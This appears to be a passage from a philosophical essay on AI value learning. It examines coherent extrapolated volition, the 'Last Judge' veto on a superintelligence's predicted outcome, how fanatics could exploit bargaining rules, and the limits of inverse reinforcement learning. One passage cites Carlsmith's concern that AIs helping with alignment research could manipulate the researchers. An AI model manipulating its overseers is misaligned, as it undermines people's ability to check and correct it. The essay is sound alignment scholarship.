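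He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what computer code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education to answer. The different people he could become would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But even today's Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, so we can work out some of what he would want without knowing the rest.

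### What the AI is supposed to imagine

Yudkowsky's definition is a string of conditions, which he admits is more poetry than engineering. Four of them describe how the AI should change people in its model of them:

- *Knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is.
- *Thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough.
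- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. So Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI models people talking to and influencing one another, and not each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.

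Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI should act where its predictions converge and where different people's wishes support one another, and leave options open elsewhere. It should also extrapolate each person's wishes in the way that person would want, so it should not count Fred's hatred if he wouldn't want it to.

Knowing more and thinking faster are close to the full information that Railton gave his adviser. Wishing to be a different person is closer to Frankfurt's higher-order desires, and the two kinds of correction can conflict. The man in the experiments on the true self believed that homosexuality was wrong but desired other men. If the AI begins by making him more the person he wishes he were, it may remove the desire. If it begins by teaching him more, he may give up the belief and no longer wish to lose the desire. The order in which the AI applies the conditions could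 therefore determine the result. Yudkowsky allows programmers to try a second order if the first produces no agreement, but that rule doesn't help if each order produces agreement on something different.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far we can trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain bitterly if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

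These measures separate several cases that earlier theories tended to run together:

| Case | Spread | Muddle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man at the unsafe bridge | Low | Low | Short |
| The novice | High, since the runs split 55 to 45 | Low, since she would be content in either life | Medium |
| Someone who would rather be single if married, and married if single | Low | High | Short |
| Fred, asked for the code of a superintelligence | High | Unknown | Medium or long |

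For the novice, the AI would notice that its predictions diverge and leave the choice to her. This improves on a theory that always produces an answer, but it depends on the AI varying the right conditions. If every run began in the city, the AI would greatly underestimate the spread.

Yudkowsky thinks that a person acting on someone else's behalf should depart only slightly from what that person says they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky holds this because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running their lives. He recognises exceptions, such as parents and children, and he doesn't extend the rule to an all-powerful genie. If Fred demands something fatal and tells the genie to stop arguing,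 the genie doesn't help him by obeying.

Since the reason is about human failings, it would not apply to a machine that predicted well and had no urge to interfere. Such a machine would answer the evidence question but not all of Berlin's complaint, because Fred still would not have made the choice it predicted. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying that CEV has no moral authority and that someone who disagrees with its results has no duty to change his mind. But the AI would act on those results anyway, so it might overrule Fred even though he still disagreed.

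Bosanquet's procedure also corrected a person's will so much that they might not recognize it. He did not see this as an objection, and thought the state could enforce what the corrected will required. Yudkowsky sees it as a reason for caution, and thinks that the further an AI extrapolates, the less it should act on the result. His procedure also adds facts that the person lacks, so Hobhouse's argument from unseen implications is weaker against him. Bosanquet and Yudkowsky both rely on a person's wish to be better, and both expect people's corrected wishes to be more compatible than their present ones. But Bosanquet thought institutions had already done much of the correcting, whereas Yudkowsky would have an AI model the people themselves. Hobhouse's two officials would make more progress with such a model than with a pension law, if they could check it.

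### How much agreement is enough

In Yudkowsky's scheme, agreement grows with the number of people who share a wish and with how strongly and steadily they hold it. It shrinks as more people oppose the wish, although muddled opposition counts for less. This differs from a simple majority vote, because a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%.

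He gives no formula, but an invented one shows how this could happen. Each side's score is the number of people multiplied by the strength of their wish, halved if the wish is muddled. If 60 people in every hundred want something with strength 1 and are muddled about it, they score 30. If 10 oppose it with strength 5 and no muddle, they score 50 and win. The formula requires a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, which Arrow thought we couldn't have. It also favours fanatics. A man who has hated his neighbours for forty years, and has a complete theory justifying it, would score highly because his wish is strong and unmuddled, unless reflection changed him.

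The scheme also demands more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Wrongly preventing something usually does less harm than wrongly imposing it. But enough prohibitions can amount to an instruction. If the AI stopped the novice from going to the city, going home, or joining any other order, it would in effect have sent her to this convent.

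Yudkowsky says it took him two days to change his mind about these rules. He decided he had confused a Nice Place to Live, his name for a society that people might enjoy living in, managed according to their extrapolated wishes, with the *initial dynamic*. The initial dynamic is the program that the AI starts with, which only has to work out what people would want to put in its place. He moved the rules about agreement from the initial dynamic to the Nice Place to Live, because if the program required broad compromise before anyone could change it, people might never agree enough to replace it with something better. He left open the possibility of putting the rules back if they didn't cause this kind of inertia.

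Yudkowsky called the essay's confusion of these two purposes obsolete, but he kept the proposal. People sometimes report, wrongly, that he abandoned CEV almost as soon as he had published it.

Even with this revision, the starting program has to combine billions of wishes to find out what people would replace it with, and it can't use a rule that they haven't chosen yet. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must supply a good enough rule, and that different good rules might lead to different final results. He doesn't mind this as long as people end up somewhere good. That is reasonable if the alternatives are about equally good, like driving on the left or on the right, but the programmers would still have helped to pick one of several outcomes that humanity could have endorsed.

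### The later version

The fullest later account is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference entry from 2016 with later additions. It proposes that the AI do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The AI would act only where most people, changed in these ways, would predictably want the same thing. For example, it would prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly all of them would still object to that, but it would not intervene in the choice of pizza toppings, because they might still disagree about those.

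"Coherent" therefore describes which wishes the AI acts on, and doesn't mean that people's wishes will agree. LessWrong's wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that where several outcomes are possible, the AI should keep satisfactory options open and not try to choose between them itself.

Arbital also covers people who contradict themselves. Suppose a man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. His preferences form a cycle, as the village's votes did. A helpful AI could offer him all three at once and see which he picked, or give him whichever he would enjoy most. It could also make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous and let him choose, or work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences were circular. The four methods might produce different pizzas, but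 any of them would be better than giving him no pizza. This is a sensible answer when all the options are acceptable and he can have a different pizza tomorrow, but the novice can't go back and spend their youth differently.

If the AI found no agreement at all, even against turning people into paperclips, the entry recommends suspecting that extrapolation was defined wrongly. The programmers should then rethink the definition, but not a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose faults they had failed to notice. This advice is surely right for paperclips, since we have excellent evidence from elsewhere that people don't want to die. On a disputed question, however, programmers who kept the results that showed agreement and revised the ones that didn't would be counting only the evidence they wanted to find.

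Another argument for CEV is that people who disagree about the answer could still agree on the method. Arbital compares them to two scientists with different estimates of an electron's mass. Neither would want an AI to assume the other's figure, but both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence by the ordinary rules of probability. The comparison suits politics, because people have less reason to fight over a method when they don't yet know what it will favour. But it doesn't show that the method will find an answer, since both scientists already believe that the electron has a mass, much as Condorcet's voters already have a correct answer to look for.

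Using the method requires deciding which people to include. The entry proposes everyone now alive, including infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead and other animals, though the people included could still choose to protect them. It defends this as a *Schelling point*, a choice that people can settle on because it stands out. A commenter on the page doubts that it stands out much. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they may not avoid conflict with these groups.

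### Checking the result

Yudkowsky declined to write a bill of rights into the starting program. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He admits that without one, 80% of people might, even after extrapolation, vote to exclude the other 20%. As a safeguard, he would let programmers refuse to run the system but not adjust it to suit themselves. They could try about three definitions before giving up. Choosing one of three gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice.

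One possible check is a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. In Arbital's version, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that nobody can learn what was wrong and start adjusting the result to their own taste.

A judge who was horrified by our future could be reacting to a catastrophe or to moral progress, and it would be hard to tell which. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. The experiments on the true self make this more worrying, since people tend to see a change as an expression of someone's real self when they approve of it. A judge can still catch the crudest failures, such as an AI that is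 about to turn everyone into paperclips, because recognising them takes no subtle moral judgement.

Arbital also considers what to do if most people turn out to be selfish at heart. Suppose 90% of humanity, after any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The entry suggests this procedure:

1. Work out what everyone alive would agree in wanting.
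2. Work out what the people who contributed to the project would want, weighted by their contribution, and let them approve or reject the first result without amending it.
3. If they reject it, start again from everyone, but leave out whatever parts of people's extrapolated decision-making would, given unchecked power, act without any concern for others.
4. Let the contributors approve or reject the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

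The contributors' extrapolated selves cast the vote, so it helps only if they are kinder than everyone else's extrapolated selves. Nobody has shown that people who build AI are kinder than average. Step 3 also adds a moral requirement, that a person's will must include concern for others, which resembles the one Green used to exclude the forger. Arbital defends this requirement as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others leave him out. That is a good answer to him, but it means the project has decided in advance to obey only the will of the considerate part of humanity.

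How often such a fallback would be needed depends on whether cruelty survives reflection. People who discuss CEV now argue about this, and they also use the term for one person's ideal will. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, takes the hopeful view, though he agrees that Putin has done some terrible things. Fred's hatred of Steve fits that view, since it conflicts with Fred's own principles. But a man who enjoys cruelty and sees nothing wrong with it has no such conflict, and more knowledge might only help him find new ways to be cruel.

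### What a few fanatics could demand

Even a tiny number of cruel people could be a problem, depending on how the AI settles disagreements. Arbital borrows a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each extrapolated person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain and then vote, but while bargaining they must assume that one of them, picked at random, will decide the outcome. This protects minorities by letting them concentrate their influence on the issues they care about most. For example, a few people who care deeply about animals can prioritize protecting them when most people care only a little about the things that would hurt animals.

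Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this version of CEV also gives fanatics enormous power. Suppose some people sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. If the delegates reach no agreement, a fanatic might win the draw, so the other delegates will concede a lot to avoid that.

In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky puts numbers on this. Let 1% of people be fanatics, and let the Hell they want for the others be 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, then Hell is worth −100, and an ordinary person who leaves things to chance can expect

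$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

This is less than 0, so the other 99% would do better to give the fanatics the entire future and get nothing. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the expected value would fall to −9.01, and the 99% would agree to a punishment worth −9. In general, if *p* is the share of fanatics and Hell is *k* times as bad as Heaven is good, failing to reach a deal is worse than getting nothing whenever *k* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. For one fanatic in a million, Hell would have to be about a million times as bad. Cederborg thinks a sufficiently clever AI could always devise something worse.

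The result depends on the random-dictator baseline. If the delegates assumed instead that nothing would happen unless they agreed, a fanatic could no longer threaten anyone with Hell. But every baseline favours somebody, and Cederborg points out that under ordinary voting, any majority that voted together, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Under his own remedy, a wish about another person, say Steve, would count only if it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. This excludes the wishes of fanatics who simply want to hurt people, but it works less well against an inquisitor who sincerely believes that burning heretics saves their souls. To reply that burning Steve isn't good for him, we need a theory of what is good for Steve, which his ideal will was supposed to give us. An abbess who wanted to keep the novice in the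 convent for the novice's own good would pass even more easily. Requiring the affected person's approval in every case would block both wishes, but it would also block some wishes on behalf of infants, who can't approve of anything yet.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees that the objection is reason enough to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it was probably never a good thing for people of ordinary human intelligence to attempt. He has not given up the ideal, and the Arbital entry presents CEV as the best use of a superintelligence if its builders could trust themselves to aim it at a very complicated target. But it reserves CEV for a second AI. The first should carry out limited tasks that get humanity out of immediate danger, and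 people could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards.

### Using the ideal will only as evidence

CEV works out what each person would want before combining the results, so it seems to inherit Sobel's objections to ideal advisers. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson replied in 2013 that an ideal adviser theory has to give a plausible answer in every case because it *defines* what is good for someone. They argued that CEV only has to help an AI *find out* what is good for people, accurately enough to build something they would be glad to live in.

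This reply is strong when we have some independent way to check the answer. A doctor can estimate what Lonnie needs without being right about every detail, and we can tell later whether he feels better. The reply is weaker for the novice. If her ideal will is only evidence of what is good for her, Sobel's objections are reasons to doubt that evidence. If it determines what is good for her, they apply to what the AI is trying to estimate.

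Arbital takes something like the second view. It pairs CEV with a theory of ethics in which, when a person asks what is right, the answer is what an idealised version of that person would want. Someone who accepts both can't answer Sobel's objection by saying that CEV is only a method for finding out what is right. They can still say that a rough answer is good enough for the most urgent purposes. For example, we can know that the novice wants her pneumonia treated without resolving the first kiss problem.

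Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrate their reply with a parliament made up of different versions of one person. An AI would simulate several versions of her, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and they would settle disagreements by voting and trading. Nobody has to live every life, forget it and then remember it, so the objections about amnesia no longer apply directly.

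But most of Sobel's problems return as questions about how to build the parliament. Someone has to choose which versions of her sit in it, and the authors admit that if most of the available lives would drive her mad, random selection could produce a mad majority. Giving a seat to each of the novice's hundred runs would still leave someone to decide how many start in each place. Trading might produce a compromise, such as a convent that runs a school in the city, but it wouldn't settle how many seats each path deserves. Cederborg's objection could also apply to versions of a single person. If one run in a hundred ended with a zealot who wanted her to suffer for her sins, and her delegates bargained as Bostrom suggested, the zealot could demand concessions from the other 99 in return for sparing her.

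A further difficulty is that none of the delegates has lived all the lives under discussion, so each may misjudge the others' lives. The paper leaves open whether the parliament's combined knowledge would be good enough. More lifelike simulations would improve accuracy, but a simulation detailed enough to capture what five years in a convent is like might itself be a person. Yudkowsky saw this problem in 2004 and wrote that forbidding such simulations might limit how well the AI could predict individuals, and might bias its results. He hoped that whole populations would be easier to predict. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal, without knowing which people. That could be enough for what he calls emergency first aid to civilisation, but it wouldn't help the novice, who wants to know about herself.

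The authors also concede that the parliament does not clearly resolve Sobel's worry that the improved selves might think the actual person better off dead. An engineer could forbid the delegates to recommend death, but a dying person sometimes reasonably wants to die, and a delegate who despised the actual person's life could still give other bad advice.

### Which way of thinking is ours?

All these designs need an AI that can apply phrases like "the people we wished we were" to situations nobody has met before. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats this as one of the main tasks of philosophy. We take a concept that works well enough in familiar cases and extend it to an unfamiliar one by adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together.

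Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is all right to use pigs in medical experiments. People may disagree about this even if they start with the same values. Suppose two sisters were both brought up to be kind to animals and to put human lives first. One might extend these values by asking what the pigs feel and the other by asking what the patients need, and each could think she had understood their upbringing correctly. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively right extension. We may still care a great deal that an AI extends our values in our way, even if we have no clear idea what that way is.

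Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's *capability* to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from its *disposition* to do that kind and not some other. We would want both, but he expects a superintelligence to have the capability, so he worries more about the disposition. CEV faces a problem even if the AI has both. If the sisters' two methods are equally human, an AI that understood people perfectly would know both methods but couldn't determine from that knowledge which to use. Carlsmith compares asking whose philosophy an AI should follow with asking whose wishes it should serve.

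Yudkowsky's definition leaves such questions to people, since the AI is supposed to extrapolate them as they would wish to be extrapolated. Carlsmith's discussion of manipulation shows why asking them may not settle the matter. An AI might be able to predict that a person's answer would depend on how it explained the case. It would then have to decide which explanation was fair before it could ask her, and that may be what it wanted to ask about. The three nuns who described the convent to the novice could also choose how to present it, but they couldn't predict exactly what each description would make her do.

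Carlsmith doesn't think we have to solve all this before building advanced AI. He argues that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and usually recover, and that we don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. He would rather get help with the harder questions from AIs that follow instructions than trust an AI to reflect without limit and then run the universe. This is close to Yudkowsky's plan, which leaves CEV until later. But Carlsmith also thinks we don't need to know now what procedure would eventually answer these questions, whereas CEV was an attempt to specify one. He makes a partial exception for manipulation, because the AIs that help with this research will probably be able to manipulate the researchers from the start.

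## Whether behaviour can reveal what a person wants

An AI must learn a person's current wishes before it can extrapolate them, and much of its evidence will be what the person does. The main method for learning from this evidence is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

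Inferring what people want from their behaviour can be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

To infer what people want from what they do, we need an assumption about how they fall short of their aims. A driver who misses her turning in fog, for example, doesn't want to be on the wrong road. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such an assumption a *behavioural model*, and say that a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology and related fields. Most methods use a very simple model, in which people try to choose the best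 option but make random errors.

### Smoking on eight evenings out of ten

Suppose Ruth smokes on 8 evenings out of 10, year after year. In the standard model of noisy choice, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, also use, people choose an option more often the more reward it brings them. For a choice between two options, the model gives

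$$\frac{P(\text{smoking})}{P(\text{not smoking})}=e^{\beta d}$$

Here *d* is how much more reward Ruth gets from smoking than from not smoking, and *β* is her rationality, in the narrow sense of how reliably she does what she prefers. If *β* is 0, she might as well toss a coin. If it is very large, she almost always takes the option she prefers. Ruth smokes four times as often as she doesn't, so *βd* must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Her behaviour fixes this product and nothing else:

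| What Ruth might be like | Preference for smoking (*d*) | Rationality (*β*) | Predicted evenings out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mildly prefers smoking and chooses carefully | 0.5 | 2.77 | 8 |
| She strongly prefers smoking and chooses carelessly | 5 | 0.277 | 8 |
| She prefers not to smoke and usually does the opposite | −1 | −1.39 | 8 |

Whether a preference counts as mild or strong depends partly on how much one unit of reward is, which we haven't specified. Another choice could give us a comparison. If Ruth has coffee rather than tea on 9 mornings out of 10, the product for that choice is ln 9, or about 2.20. So if she is equally careful in both choices, her preference for coffee is about 1.6 times as strong as her preference for smoking. But people who worry about addiction doubt that a smoker is as much in control in the evening as she is at breakfast.

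A preference against smoking would reverse what helps her, so it is more than a change of units. The standard model excludes it by requiring that *β* is never negative. That requirement seems sensible for a person's behaviour as a whole, since nobody could get through a day doing the opposite of everything they wanted, but it is less obviously right for a single habit. Frankfurt's unwilling smoker and his delighted one could both smoke on 8 evenings out of 10, yet a helpful AI might hide the cigarettes from the unwilling smoker and fetch them for the delighted one.

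### Planners, rewards and policies

One might hope to settle the matter by watching Ruth in many more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this isn't enough. Their paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, describes a person with three things:

- A *reward function R* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and represents what the person wants.
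- A *policy π* states what the person does in each situation.
- A *planner p* turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with a person's observed policy *π* if together they produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner can be paired with that reward function to produce that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*.

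So even if we knew what Ruth would do in every possible situation, we could still attribute any wish at all to her. That knowledge would include what she would say if we asked her what she wants, because speaking is something she does. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

The policies in the paper leave nothing to chance, so suppose that Ruth's mother visits on 2 evenings out of 10, and that Ruth smokes on all the others. The paper gives three *degenerate* pairs, which fit perfectly and are useless:

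| Pair | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|
| (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) | She wants nothing. Her planner makes her smoke unless her mother is there, whatever she wants. |
| (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>) | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. |
| (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>) | She wants to do the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option. |

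Here *p*<sub>g</sub> is a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and *R*<sub>π</sub> assigns 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else.

An AI that couldn't choose between such pairs would struggle to help. Suppose it must either buy Ruth cigarettes or hide them, and that the right choice is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1. If it simply picks one, it may fall 2 points short of the best result. If it tosses a coin, its expected shortfall is 1 point whatever she wants, and no other method can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever an agent does without knowing the reward function, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

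### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One would expect this to rule out a Ruth who wants the opposite of everything she does. The main result of the paper is that it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

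1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the degenerate pairs from it, again with very little extra code.
3. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

A realistic account of Ruth is probably longer than a degenerate one. It has to describe how much she enjoys smoking, how she weighs her health, and why her mother's opinion matters, and it has to quantify her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for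 wine. The usual preference for simplicity halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of code. If the realistic account needed just 20 bits more than the degenerate one, it would get about a millionth as much weight.

This last part of the argument is a conjecture, because without a formal definition of a realistic account, nobody can prove how long one must be. But another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with Ruth's policy, so is (−*p*, −*R*), which reverses both her wishes and her response to them. Writing the reversed pair takes little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives us little reason to conclude that Ruth wants healthy lungs rather than diseased ones.

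If the two descriptions differed by only 10 bits, weighting by simplicity would favour the shorter by about 1,000 to 1, though the theorem doesn't establish which is shorter. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, but the designer would already have to know that account.

They also consider other measures. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Ruth wants nothing on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

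### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the evidence question. Ruth could have a definite wish to stop smoking even if her behaviour alone didn't reveal it. The theorem assumes that the observer can already predict everything she does, which in physics would usually be enough. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, makes a comparison with two theories of gravity that always give the same predictions. An engineer can use either theory, but someone who wants to help Ruth needs to know what she wants as well as what she will do.

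The theorem also applies only to behaviour, and looking inside a person might tell us more. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Only four tens could beat her hand. She may want his money and think the cards favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half.

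This is a good answer if we know what the parts of the program stand for. But a variable named "chance of winning" could stand for something else, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. If Alice were human, most of us would just watch what she did once she knew Bob's cards. The paper agrees that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue money and love.

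People do judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonably rational behaviour, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. The man at Mill's bridge is easy to understand because everyone assumes that people don't want to fall into rivers. Nobody could prove this from his behaviour alone, but it would be unreasonable to doubt it.

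### Which parts of a reward can be recovered

Suppose we accept the noisy-choice model and know Ruth's *β*. We might still be unable to tell what she likes about smoking, because a cigarette tonight can affect tomorrow. Suppose that smoking leaves her calm the next evening, and that otherwise she is restless. Two reward functions explain her behaviour equally well:

- She gets 1 for each cigarette, and nothing for being calm.
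- She gets nothing for cigarettes, and 1.11 for each evening that she begins calm.

If a reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today, a calm evening tomorrow is worth 1.11 × 0.9, or 1, tonight. So she has an equally strong reason to smoke in both cases. Rawat and Rust give the general rule. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward for action *a* in situation *s* to

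$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[h(s')]-h(s)$$

where *s′* is the situation that follows, *E* is its average over whatever might happen, and *γ* is the discount on the future, here 0.9. The new reward leads to exactly the same behaviour as the old one. In Ruth's case, setting *h* to −1.11 when she is calm and 0 when she is restless turns a liking for cigarettes into a liking for calm. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, this ambiguity remains however much data we collect, provided the environment doesn't change.

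Ruth's behaviour alone can't determine her reward function. It gives us two numbers, how often she smokes when calm and how often when restless, but the function contains four, one for each action in each situation. Economists often deal with this by assuming that one action has a known value, for instance that not smoking is worth 0 in both situations. That assumption selects the explanation that Ruth likes cigarettes over the one that she likes calm, because if she liked calm, she would get 1.11 on a calm evening even without smoking. The assumption is convenient, but her behaviour gives no evidence for it, and if it is wrong, the model will still fit everything she has done so far.

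A different environment can supply the missing evidence. Suppose Ruth gets a nicotine patch that keeps her calm whatever she does. If she likes cigarettes for themselves, she will still smoke on 8 evenings out of 10. If she smoked for the calm, she now has no reason to, and the model predicts 5 evenings out of 10, because it assumes an indifferent person is equally likely to smoke or not. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their whole reward function, except for an added constant. Some predictions don't need a second environment. If we know how much Ruth minds paying, both reward functions predict the same response to a higher price for cigarettes.

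These are real advances, but they all take the behavioural model as given. If Ruth's wishes and planner were both reversed, she would respond to the patch, and to any other change of environment, in exactly the same way.

The person may also still be finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone trying different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we know only that her choices improve until she loses almost nothing on average, we can learn which kind she likes best by assuming that her latest choice was a good one, but no method is guaranteed to discover how much more she likes it. If instead she makes random errors of a known kind, and her own idea of what she likes gets more accurate over time, we can learn the strength of her preferences too. Her errors are informative because she makes them more often when she likes two films almost equally. If she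 never picked the worse film, we couldn't tell whether she found it slightly dull or unbearable.

Known biases can help as well, if we describe them correctly. Many people seem to discount the future *hyperbolically*, giving great weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a cigarette is worth 6 to Ruth and a clear chest the next day is worth 10, and she divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. On the evening itself, the cigarette is worth 6 and the clear chest 5, so she smokes. The evening before, they are worth 3 and 3.33, so she would choose not to smoke. If she locks her cigarettes away then, that is some evidence that she discounts hyperbolically, since someone who halved a reward's value for each day's delay would prefer the cigarette both times. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes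 exactly what behaviour can reveal about such people.

But if we call this pattern a bias, we assume that 10 against 6 is Ruth's real comparison and that her evening impatience is a defect in how she acts on it. We could instead describe her as liking cigarettes more in the evening than she did the day before.

According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of a person's biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a better model reduces them. Researchers have also tried to learn the model from data.

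*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns from examples pairing behaviour with the reward behind it. An experimenter can create such examples by paying people to pursue a goal, but nobody has examples that pair smokers' behaviour with their true wishes.

Stated preferences are another source of evidence. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations with comparisons in which someone says which of two courses of action is better. Starting from a list of relevant values, they try to learn what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. They test the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. Comparisons would help with Ruth, who could tell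 us that an evening without smoking is better, but we would have to assume that she meant it and was right about herself.

For many purposes none of this matters. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find a reward that leads to nearly the same behaviour, rather than the exact reward. That is enough for a robot that has to copy a skilled worker, but not for finding out what Ruth wants, because a perfect copy of her would also smoke on 8 evenings out of 10.

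### Purified preferences in economics

Economists face the same difficulty when they use people's choices to judge which policies would benefit those people. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that inferred buyers' preferences from their behaviour under very high taxes on new cars. It concluded that lowering those taxes and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most Danes. That conclusion assumes that people's choices are a good guide to what benefits them. The assumption is doubtful if people choose differently when nothing important has changed.

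In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to handle such cases. By their criterion, one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented and whenever she makes it. Applying the criterion doesn't require knowing what is going on in her mind. Suppose Ruth always decides at breakfast not to smoke that evening, but usually smokes when the evening comes. The criterion ranks neither option above the other, though it still ranks her usual brand above one she never buys.

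This approach, like acting only on what all hundred of the novice's runs agree about, rarely leads to bad advice but doesn't settle the choice we wanted help with. Bernheim and Rangel let economists get more answers by setting aside choices people made by mistake, for instance because they misunderstood what was on offer. That works for the man at the bridge, but with Ruth we would have to decide whether she is mistaken at breakfast or in the evening, and she understands cigarettes equally well at both times.

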